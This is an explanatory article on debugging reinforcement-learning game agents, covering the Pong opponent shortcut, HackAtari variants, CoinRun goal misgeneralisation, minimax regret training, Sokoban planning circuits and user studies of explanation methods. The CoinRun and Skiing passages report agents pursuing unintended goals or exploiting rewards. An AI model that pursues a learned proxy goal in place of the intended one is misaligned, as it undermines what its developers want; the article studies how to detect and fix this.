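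A map can still be a useful place to start. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent was not tracking the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero rather than a penalty. This may explain why the agent had not learned to avoid being caught.

### A policy that has to use named concepts

The agents that exposed the Pong fault are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck forces a model to describe its input in terms people understand, and then to decide from that description alone. SCoBots do this in three stages:

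1. **Objects.** A program lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as their type, position, previous position, size and colour. In the main experiments, it reads these from the game's memory, so it makes almost no mistakes.
2. **Relations.** Functions written by people calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle, or how fast the ball is moving.
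3. **Actions.** A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these numbers. VIPER then turns it into a decision tree, which becomes the policy.

A developer explains a move by following its path through the tree. In Skiing, for example, one path ends in a move to the right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In Pong, the path tested the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues had no reason to expect this test, and it led them to study how the opponent moves and then to hide the opponent.

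They repaired the agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. On ordinary Pong, SCoBots without human guidance had averaged 17.2, and the networks that took the screen as input had averaged 16.4. The repaired agents scored 17.5, which is no real change given the variation between runs. They could also play when the opponent was invisible, whereas the original agents had fallen to the level of random play.

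The score of 17.5 is the more important result. Success on the test where the opponent disappears was almost guaranteed, because the agent receives no information about the opponent. It was less certain that the agent could play well, since it had to aim without seeing where the opponent was. It managed by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

The researchers also solved the problem by changing the reward to penalise the agent when its paddle got too far above or below the ball. Agents trained this way did not depend on the opponent. This fix keeps the opponent in the list, so the agent could still use the opponent's position for aiming.

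Guidance of this kind did not always help. In Boxing, guided agents scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for unguided ones. People had removed concepts they considered unimportant, and the agents may have needed some of them. In Skiing, where scores are negative and higher is better, removing concepts and adding rewards raised the average from −23,004 to −6,530, close to the human score of −4,336. But the first extra reward, for being between the flags, taught the agent to stop there, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

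### When the game gets easier

The lazy-enemy variant is part of HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game is running. Finding the right values to change takes some investigation. In Pong, for example, two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but changing one of them has no effect because the game rewrites it at the next step.

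Many of the changes make a game easier. When people find the new version at least as easy as the old one, added difficulty can't explain an agent's failure. The first HackAtari study, by Delfosse and colleagues, compared PPO agents with small groups of people, at least three per game. The table shows average scores for some of the variants.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same agents, variant | PPO trained on the variant | People, original game | People, variant |
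|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Boxing, only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Training on a variant usually restored the score, which shows that the variant is playable and that the algorithm can learn it. But the agents were tested on the same variant they had trained on, so they might still fail just as badly after some other change.

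In Kangaroo, agents scored zero even when trained on the variant, which removes the monkeys. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but agents in the original game learn to earn points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys, they had to discover the climb by chance, and they never did. When the researchers started some attempts on higher floors, closer to the joey, the agents learned to reach it. The zero score was therefore due more to a badly designed reward and poor exploration than to a misleading visual cue.

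A larger study followed from the same group in Darmstadt. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents from six learning algorithms, plus several that receive objects instead of a full image, on 32 variants of 17 games. None had trained on the variants. The researchers measured the change in each agent's score relative to a random player:

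change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (original score − random score on original)] ÷ |original score − random score on original|

A change of −100 percent means that the agent has become no better than random. On Pong, where a random player scores −20.6 on both versions, the scores give the following changes:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
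| DQN, a network trained by Q-learning | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA, which uses a more complex network | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO given object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The object masks remove the background and leave only the objects, including the opponent. Agents given this input still kept most of their score, as did IMPALA, so agents that can see the opponent don't always learn the shortcut. People improved but still lost heavily, and a PPO agent with a broken shortcut did only slightly worse than they did. The comparison measures how each player responds to a change and is weak evidence of who is better at Pong.

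Across all the variants, every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. On 15 variants chosen for a comparison with people, IMPALA's score fell by more than half in ten games, and the other five algorithms did worse. In the human study, 128 participants each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more, and then played its variant for 15. Their scores rose on the variant in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changes the maze.

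Some of the human improvement may be due to practice, because everyone played the variant last and no group played the original game twice. People could also learn during those 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed. These differences make the gap look larger than it would under equal conditions, but practice is unlikely to explain all of the gap. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and in one variant the cars stand still, so it only has to walk across. People's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8 and IMPALA's from 33 to 35, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0.

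Blüml and colleagues take the falls in performance as evidence that agents consistently learn shortcuts. This is well supported for Pong, because the tree identified the cue and the variant removed it. For many other games, as with DQN and the stationary cars, the fall shows that something in the policy depends on the original conditions, but finding out what would take a separate investigation.

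Agents that work with objects did better overall, and SCoBots had the smallest average drop in performance, about 20 percent. The advantage was clearest when only colours changed. Turning the paddle and ball red in Breakout cut PPO's score from 391 to 4, while an agent that received object masks without colour went from 259 to 256. Changes to gameplay were harder to handle. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, the same type of agent dropped from 33 to 0.

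### Faults outside the list of concepts

The Pong case shows that a concept bottleneck can reveal a fault that nobody suspected when choosing the concepts. The list contained general-purpose properties and relations, such as distance and speed, and training combined them into a readable policy that exposed the player's reliance on its opponent's paddle. A fault would still stay hidden if it involved concepts missing from the list.

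If the researchers had left out the opponent from the start, the tree could not have revealed the shortcut, but the agent could not have used it either. This is true only because every decision has to pass through the named concepts. Some related designs also pass unnamed information to the part that chooses actions, a side channel that Delfosse and colleagues deliberately left out.

This answer does not extend to ordinary networks, which take the screen image as input. The tree gave the researchers a good idea of what might be wrong with those networks, but they had to confirm it by changing the game. If a network relied on something no concept describes, such as a faint pattern in the background, a SCoBot trained on the same game would not reveal it.

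A missing concept can also make the readable agent worse. SCoBots have no good way to represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man because it is not an object. Removing all the relations, even those that could be worked out from the objects, made the decision trees do worse in six of nine games, but noticeably hurt the neural versions in only one. A network can subtract one position from another to get a distance, but each test in these trees uses a single number, so a tree needs many tests to approximate the same calculation.

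The inputs' names are only as reliable as the program that assigns them. Outside Atari, a developer usually can't read an object's position from memory and would need a learned detector. To imitate an imperfect one, the researchers hid 5 percent of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels at random. The neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But a learned detector can also make systematic errors. If it had trained on ordinary Pong, it might estimate the position of a flickering ball from the opponent's paddle. The tree would then appear to follow the ball, and the shortcut would be hidden inside the detector. Freezing the opponent would still expose the shortcut, because that test doesn't depend on the inputs' names.

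## CoinRun and Sokoban: looking inside a game player's network

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an enemy, a buzzsaw or lava on the way ends the attempt, and only the coin gives a reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen, so a program generates as many levels as training requires. Because the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can earn full reward by looking for the coin or by running right, and its score doesn't show which it has learned.

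CoinRun agents are usually ordinary networks that take the screen as input and lack the named concepts that exposed the Pong shortcut. To find out what these agents have learned, researchers have moved the coin and examined the numbers inside the network.

### When the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. This differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.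 The researchers consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a network acts as if it had a goal, based on the path an agent takes. The test compares how probable that path is for an agent that pursues some reward, averaged over many possible rewards, with how probable it is for a policy that has no particular goal, averaged over many possible policies. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the reward is low and goal-seeking explains the path better. They did this calculation in a gridworld. In CoinRun, they instead compared specific goals the agent might have learned, such as running right or heading for the tall wall beside the coin. Further tests favoured running right.

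An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same fault, reports that an agent trained in the usual way on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a crude policy that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better.

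When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. The 2023 paper also reports success with an agent that kept learning on the altered levels without receiving rewards there.

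Other goals were harder to correct. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner during training, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the target was a yellow line. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training had shown the agent whether colour or shape mattered, so a developer who cared about shape would have had to anticipate this.

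### Seeing a buzzsaw and ignoring it

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined a CoinRun network that failed only about one level in 200. The network passes a single 64-by-64-pixel image through five convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns wherever they appear. It then outputs a probability for each action, along with a single number called the value. Because the coin is the only reward, the value is essentially an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

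The researchers used attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the parts of the network that contributed to it. The saliency maps made for Pong did something similar by blurring the picture. The researchers applied attribution to the third convolutional layer, which has many channels that each respond to some pattern. They grouped channels that tended to be active together into a few features and coloured the screen to show where each feature raised or lowered the value.

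Hilton and colleagues still had to find out what each feature responded to. The usual form of feature visualisation starts with random noise and adjusts the picture until the chosen part of the network responds strongly, but for this network it produced only clouds of colour. They think this is because the game takes little visual skill, so the network can rely on small arrangements of pixels, which work in the game but lead to unpredictable responses to other pictures. They had more success collecting the patches of real game screens that each feature responded to most strongly. These showed coins, buzzsaws, enemies and the ends of platforms, though some features remained ambiguous, such as one they labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

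The resulting display helped Hilton and colleagues explain individual failures. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in the air. The network has no memory, so the agent steered as though the buzzsaw had gone, and hit it when it reappeared. They also found harmless errors. The network's value estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent when a yellowish shape in the background looked like a coin, and fell from 94 to 85 percent when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the examples don't show how often the display would explain a failure.

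To test their labels, the researchers changed the network's weights by hand so that it would ignore one kind of object. If the network used a feature to detect buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
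|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly had the predicted effect. Failures involving enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

The edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit them in 32.20 percent of levels. The edit caused only about 39 percent as many extra collisions as invisibility did, and repeating it raised this to around half before other abilities suffered. The network therefore has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Similarly, a developer who repairs a fault by removing the feature behind it may leave other features that produce the same behaviour.

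The coin feature requires even more caution to interpret. It raised the network's value estimate, but that is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach coins, because the part of a network that estimates value (the critic) can learn something different from the part that chooses actions (the actor). In their own CoinRun agents, on a slightly different version of the game, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned to associate reward with a location, while the actor had learned to move right.

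Hilton and colleagues also found that networks were easier to interpret if they had trained on more levels. Two researchers judged an average of 20 percent of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 84 percent in those trained on 100,000. The networks trained on 100,000 levels also completed about 99 percent of unseen levels, compared with 63 percent for those trained on 100. The judging was subjective and not fully blind, and Hilton and colleagues call their explanation, that varied training leads to interpretable features, "highly unproven". Varied layouts don't prevent goal misgeneralisation, because the coin can still be at the end of every level.

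### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Moving 2 percent of the coins works if the developer already suspects that the coin's position is the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that doesn't require this knowledge. It is based on regret, which is how far a policy's return on a level falls short of the best possible return:

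G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on that level, and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. If we ignore discounting, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return of at least 0.999. Ordinary training maximises the average return, which correcting this behaviour would raise by at most 0.001. But when the cheese is somewhere else and the mouse misses it, the regret is 1, the maximum possible.

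Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is a mix of levels. A second program, the adversary, chooses the mix on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on it. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learned to look for it.

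The paper proves that this works under ideal conditions. Suppose returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and training can end with any policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best. If the levels that distinguish the two goals make up at most a share ε of training, such a policy can pursue the wrong goal on every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible can't. If the agent can see the whole level, that policy's return is at most ε below the best on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the available levels include some where the goals differ, and that the reward is correct there.

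The researchers tested the idea in three maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, Keys and Chests, the agent earned rewards for opening chests but could learn to collect keys for their own sake. The share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and the researchers also tried zero and 100 percent. They then tested the agents only on levels that distinguished the goals.

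The researchers compared ordinary random sampling with two kinds of adversary. Prioritised level replay stores levels with high regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL does the same, but also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones. Both methods require the best possible return on a level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, which is possible in simple mazes, or used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level.

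With random sampling, about 10 percent of the training levels had to distinguish the goals for the agent to learn to pursue the right one in the corner game and in Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 percent of the levels distinguished the goals. ACCEL with exact regret did best: its agents pursued the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

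The less advanced versions failed when such levels were too rare. When there were none, the adversary had nothing to find, although ACCEL could still succeed if its changes could create them, such as by moving the cheese. The most worrying failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is zero when it opens one, even though it could have opened two more, so the adversary does not prioritize that level. Exact regret avoids this problem, but developers can rarely calculate it for more complex tasks.

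Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested mazes rather than CoinRun. Random sampling already works in CoinRun when 2 percent of the coins move, so it isn't clear how much their method would add there. They also trained their agents from scratch. The method is meant to prevent a fault, and using it doesn't require knowing what happens inside the network.

### Reading future moves in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Good players have to look ahead, and researchers wanted to know whether networks also look ahead.

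The network, called DRC, has no built-in simulator of the game, but it plays very well, and better still if it gets extra time before its first move. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers, called activations, for every square of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether these activations contained information about the agent's future moves. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the next box would leave it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

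A probe calculates a score for each answer k by multiplying the square's 32 activations, g, by 32 learned weights and adding up the results:

score for k = wₖ · g

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of the agent playing, with each square labelled by what later happened there, and tested them on another 1,000. A probe has only 160 weights, so it can do little computation by itself.

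Most squares never hold a box, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions of an answer that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged it over the five answers. Probes on the second layer's activations scored 0.93 out of 1 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent, while probes given only the square's contents scored 0.25 and 0.23. When the probes were also given the eight surrounding squares, those using activations scored 0.95 for boxes and those using only the board scored 0.52. The network had therefore computed information about its future moves that was hard to read from the board.

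But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. To find out whether the agent used it, the researchers changed the activations by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

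| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly did better, though random weights succeeded surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied a lot. The levels were also simple, and the 200 of each kind came from only 25 designs, each rotated and reflected to make eight versions.

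In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on hard levels from a standard collection, using a DRC network they had trained themselves. Their box probe had an F1 of 86.4 percent and could predict over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Their edits set the probe's scores more precisely, but made a box move in the chosen direction only 49.3 percent of the time. The edits often failed when the push would have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted any edit where the box could be redirected in at least one of the three other directions.

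For the agent's own moves, the probe's F1 was 72.3 percent, but edits succeeded only 7.1 percent of the time, or 20.7 percent by the looser measure. A developer relying on the F1 score alone would have greatly overestimated how much this information controlled the agent.

### How the network plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan directly from the network's channels, without probes. The network stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all squares, so it forms a map of the board. Some channels are active on exactly the squares where a box will later move in a particular direction, and others do the same for the agent. The researchers identified 59 of these path channels by inspecting all the channels by hand.

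They tested this by erasing what channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Because the number of channels erased could explain part of this difference, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 percent. Directly editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 percent of cases, slightly more than with the 2024 probe. Editing the agent channels worked in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. The agent channels only affect the agent when it isn't pushing a box, which may partly explain why both of these figures are low.

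The network's weights also show how the plan develops. Activity starts near boxes and targets, then spreads forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time, until the two paths meet. A wall produces negative activity, which travels back along a blocked path and weakens it so that an alternative can take over. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one prevails. The researchers found the same basic mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

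Inspecting the network can also prevent an unnecessary repair. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 work shows that this apparent bug mostly gives the network time to finish its plan. The plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 of 51 percent compared with 68 percent at similar moments elsewhere, and then improved unusually fast. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. A developer who penalised circling could end up with an agent that acts before its plan is ready.

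### What has this understanding repaired?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, is a small early example of controlling a network from the inside. They found eleven channels that track the position of the cheese, and by changing them could partly control where the mouse went. But someone has to choose the destination, and the method leaves the weights unchanged, so the mouse goes back to its old behaviour when the edits stop.

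Bush and colleagues came closer to repairing an agent, using 200 Sokoban levels that it always failed. Each level had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. The agent pushed the first box onto its target, which blocked the corridor. When it had extra time to compute before moving, it solved most of the levels. The researchers produced a similar improvement without the extra time by editing the activations to represent a plan to enter the corridor or to push the box out of the way. The results depended heavily on which layer they edited. In the second layer, edits to the agent's route worked well, but edits to the box's route did no better than random ones. The edits also require a person who already knows how to solve the level.

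Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 work extended their network more than it repaired it. The network's final stage accepted only boards of 10 by 10 squares, so they replaced it with probes that read the next move from the third layer. Without retraining the rest of the network, this version solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. The network had learned something that worked on larger boards, but the old output stage had made it unusable there.

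The clearest example of a repair comes from the 2025 study, whose network could solve a simple zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, however much computing time it had. The cause was visible in the path channels, where activity faded as the plan grew longer because the network had trained only on small boards. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25, and a 40 by 40 version of another level that it had previously failed at 30 by 30.

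This repair follows from the explanation and needs no instructions for individual levels, but it works only within a narrow range of scaling factors. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, while its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 getting stuck in a loop. Even with the smaller factor, plans still fade on much larger boards. The evidence also comes from only two kinds of hand-built level, and ruling out side effects would require comparing the network on ordinary levels before and after the repair.

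Understanding a network well enough to predict a fault doesn't always lead to a fix. The 2025 study suggested that the Sokoban network takes whichever of two routes connects to the target first, rather than comparing their lengths. This usually favours the shorter route, because plans grow one square at a time. The researchers predicted that a head start could make the network choose the longer one. They set its initial activations so that a route of 13 squares and one of seven each had two squares left to plan, and the network took the longer route. This confirmed their explanation, but they didn't repair the preference. In CoinRun, moving a few coins fixed the agent's goal although nobody had found the weights that made it run right.

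Correcting a network's goal from the inside is more ambitious than the 2025 repair, which made a plan last longer but left the goal unchanged. FAR.AI, the research group behind both of Taufeeque and colleagues' studies, describes correcting goals in *Pacing Outside the Box* as part of a longer-term research plan to detect networks that pursue goals through internal reasoning, understand those goals, and change them if they are wrong.

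In November 2026, it was still not known how much this kind of work improves safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and write that it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They list transfer to networks other than transformers, the design behind most language models, as an open problem, and neither the CoinRun network nor DRC is a transformer. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw feature could easily have done so, because it looked like a complete explanation until they tried to make the buzzsaws invisible to the network and found that it had other ways of detecting them.

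## Ms. Pac-Man: can people tell what a policy is trying to do?

The CoinRun agents earned full reward in training while pursuing the wrong goal, and Langosco and colleagues discovered this only by moving the coin. An explanation method that revealed an agent's goal would save developers from guessing what to move. But it would help only if people read its output correctly, so it has to be tested on people.

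Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with Ms. Pac-Man (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning). The player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents with the same algorithm but different rewards:

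- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** half a point for every time step the agent stays alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step the agent stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

The participants were 100 people recruited online. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of what one of the agents would do there, and the participant chose the agent's goal from the list of four. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

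### Four explanations of the same agents

The first method searches the agent's training for a moment similar to the current one and plays a video of what the agent did next. The second uses text and a chart to describe the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps. The third states the agent's next action in a sentence. The fourth is a saliency map, like the ones researchers made for Pong, which highlights whatever most influences the next action.

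| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

People clearly did better than guessing on all four goals only when they watched the video, and even then their accuracy ranged from 69.3 percent for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 40.5 percent for the one that ate dots. They mistook the dot-eater for the pill-eater slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two can look alike in a short clip because an agent heading for a pill also eats the dots in its path.

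Expected rewards helped participants identify only one of the four goals. Participants were right 50.5 percent of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but averaged only about 30 percent on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it just by noticing the minus sign.

With the description of the next action, participants identified the surviving agent's goal correctly 46.5 percent of the time, but this may partly reflect a general tendency to answer "survive". They chose it in 144 of their 400 answers across all agents, and someone who chose it that often at random would be right about 36 percent of the time when it was the correct answer. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible.

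With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the agent that was trying to die, 37 of 100 answers said it was eating dots. As with the Pong maps, people couldn't tell whether the agent was heading for a highlighted object or away from it.

The video's success is limited evidence for explanation methods, because watching it is close to simply watching the agent play. The researchers had also chosen goals that should produce visibly different behaviour. No group watched ordinary recordings, so we don't know whether finding a similar moment helped. The task was also easier than real debugging in one respect, because participants chose from four goals that included the right one, and a developer has no such list. Even so, the best participant got only nine of 16 questions right.

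Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. It helped somewhat with the video, where people were right 31 percent of the time when they felt "unconfident" and 60 percent when they felt "very confident". With the description of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 answers, and about 28 percent of those were right. They were right about half as often with this description as with the video, but said they understood the two almost equally well. Asking only how well people understood would therefore have missed most of the difference between the methods.

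### Splitting up the reward

The chart of expected rewards is a form of reward decomposition. Q estimates a sum of future rewards, so it can be split into parts that add up to the same total. The chart splits it by time. Another option is to split it by source. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that gains points from dots and loses them when a ghost catches it, this gives:

Q(s, a) = Q_dots(s, a) + Q_ghosts(s, a)

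Suppose going left has a Q of 2, made up of 5 from dots and −3 from ghosts, while going right has a Q of 1, all from dots. The agent prefers left because the extra dots outweigh the risk from ghosts, which the totals alone would not show. Splitting Q by source would also have quickly exposed the fault that Greydanus and colleagues found in their weak Ms. Pac-Man agent, because the ghost part would always have been zero.

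A split by source would not have worked in the goal test, because a chart labelled "dots" reveals the answer. Other studies have asked people different questions. Towers and colleagues describe a study by Septon and colleagues that combined reward decomposition with clips of behaviour and asked people which of two agents was better. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) generated altered game screens on which an agent would act differently, and asked people to pick the two sources of reward that mattered most to the agent. According to Towers and colleagues, people in both studies performed poorly and were too confident.

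### What different questions can measure

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose five measures for debugging, including goal identification. They want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation as well as whether they like it. Their example is a small game in which a trained soldier protects farmers from skeletons.

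| Measure | Question about the soldier | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it move north or attack? | A reader who can't follow a single decision | The purpose behind hundreds of moves |
| Goal | Is it protecting farmers or only hunting skeletons? | A wrong overall aim | A bad way of pursuing the right aim |
| Sub-goal | Is it making for the nearest bridge? | A wrong turn partway through a long task | Cases where people disagree about what the sub-goal is |
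| Counterfactual policy | What change to the scene would make it act differently? | A decision that depends on the wrong thing | Whether that dependence matters over a whole game |
| Time taken | How long does an answer take? | An explanation that is hard to use | Quick answers that are wrong |

Each measure has practical problems. Predicting the next action is easy to set up, but people may be able to guess the action without the explanation. Goal prediction requires a separately trained agent for each goal. There is no objective way to determine an agent's sub-goal, so researchers may have to label sub-goals by hand. For the counterfactual measure, it is easy to check that a change alters the action, but hard to check that no smaller change would. Response time is easy to record but very noisy. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, right answers took about as long as wrong ones for three of the methods,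 and longer only for the description of the next action, perhaps because people had to work out the purpose of the move.

The explanation also mustn't contain the answer to the test question. If it states the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action doesn't test the explanation. Similarly, showing people an altered screen that changes the agent's action already answers the counterfactual question.

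Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition without an explanation, and suggest that a plain description of the next action could sometimes serve as that condition. By that standard, the 28.7 percent result is the closest the Ms. Pac-Man study has to a baseline, and the saliency maps did worse.

None of the five measures tests whether people can find a fault. An agent that can't see part of the screen may still have the right goal, and people could identify that goal without noticing the fault. Several researchers have therefore planted faults in agents and asked people to look for them.

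### Choosing which moments to show

A developer who watches an agent play for hours will mostly see routine moves. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects short clips of the moments when the choice of action matters most, according to the agent's own estimates:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For an agent that takes the action it rates highest, this is the same gap that VIPER uses to weight its training examples. On the treasure grid, HIGHLIGHTS would therefore rank the first move far above a move on an open square. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids clips that are too similar. In the original study, the clips helped people judge which of three Pac-Man agents played better. But, like VIPER, HIGHLIGHTS can miss a danger that the agent underestimates.

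*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) compared 11 ways of choosing clips of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump across a river on logs to reach a lilypad. One of the three agents played well. The second could see cars from too far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of time. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad, and never learned to cross it.

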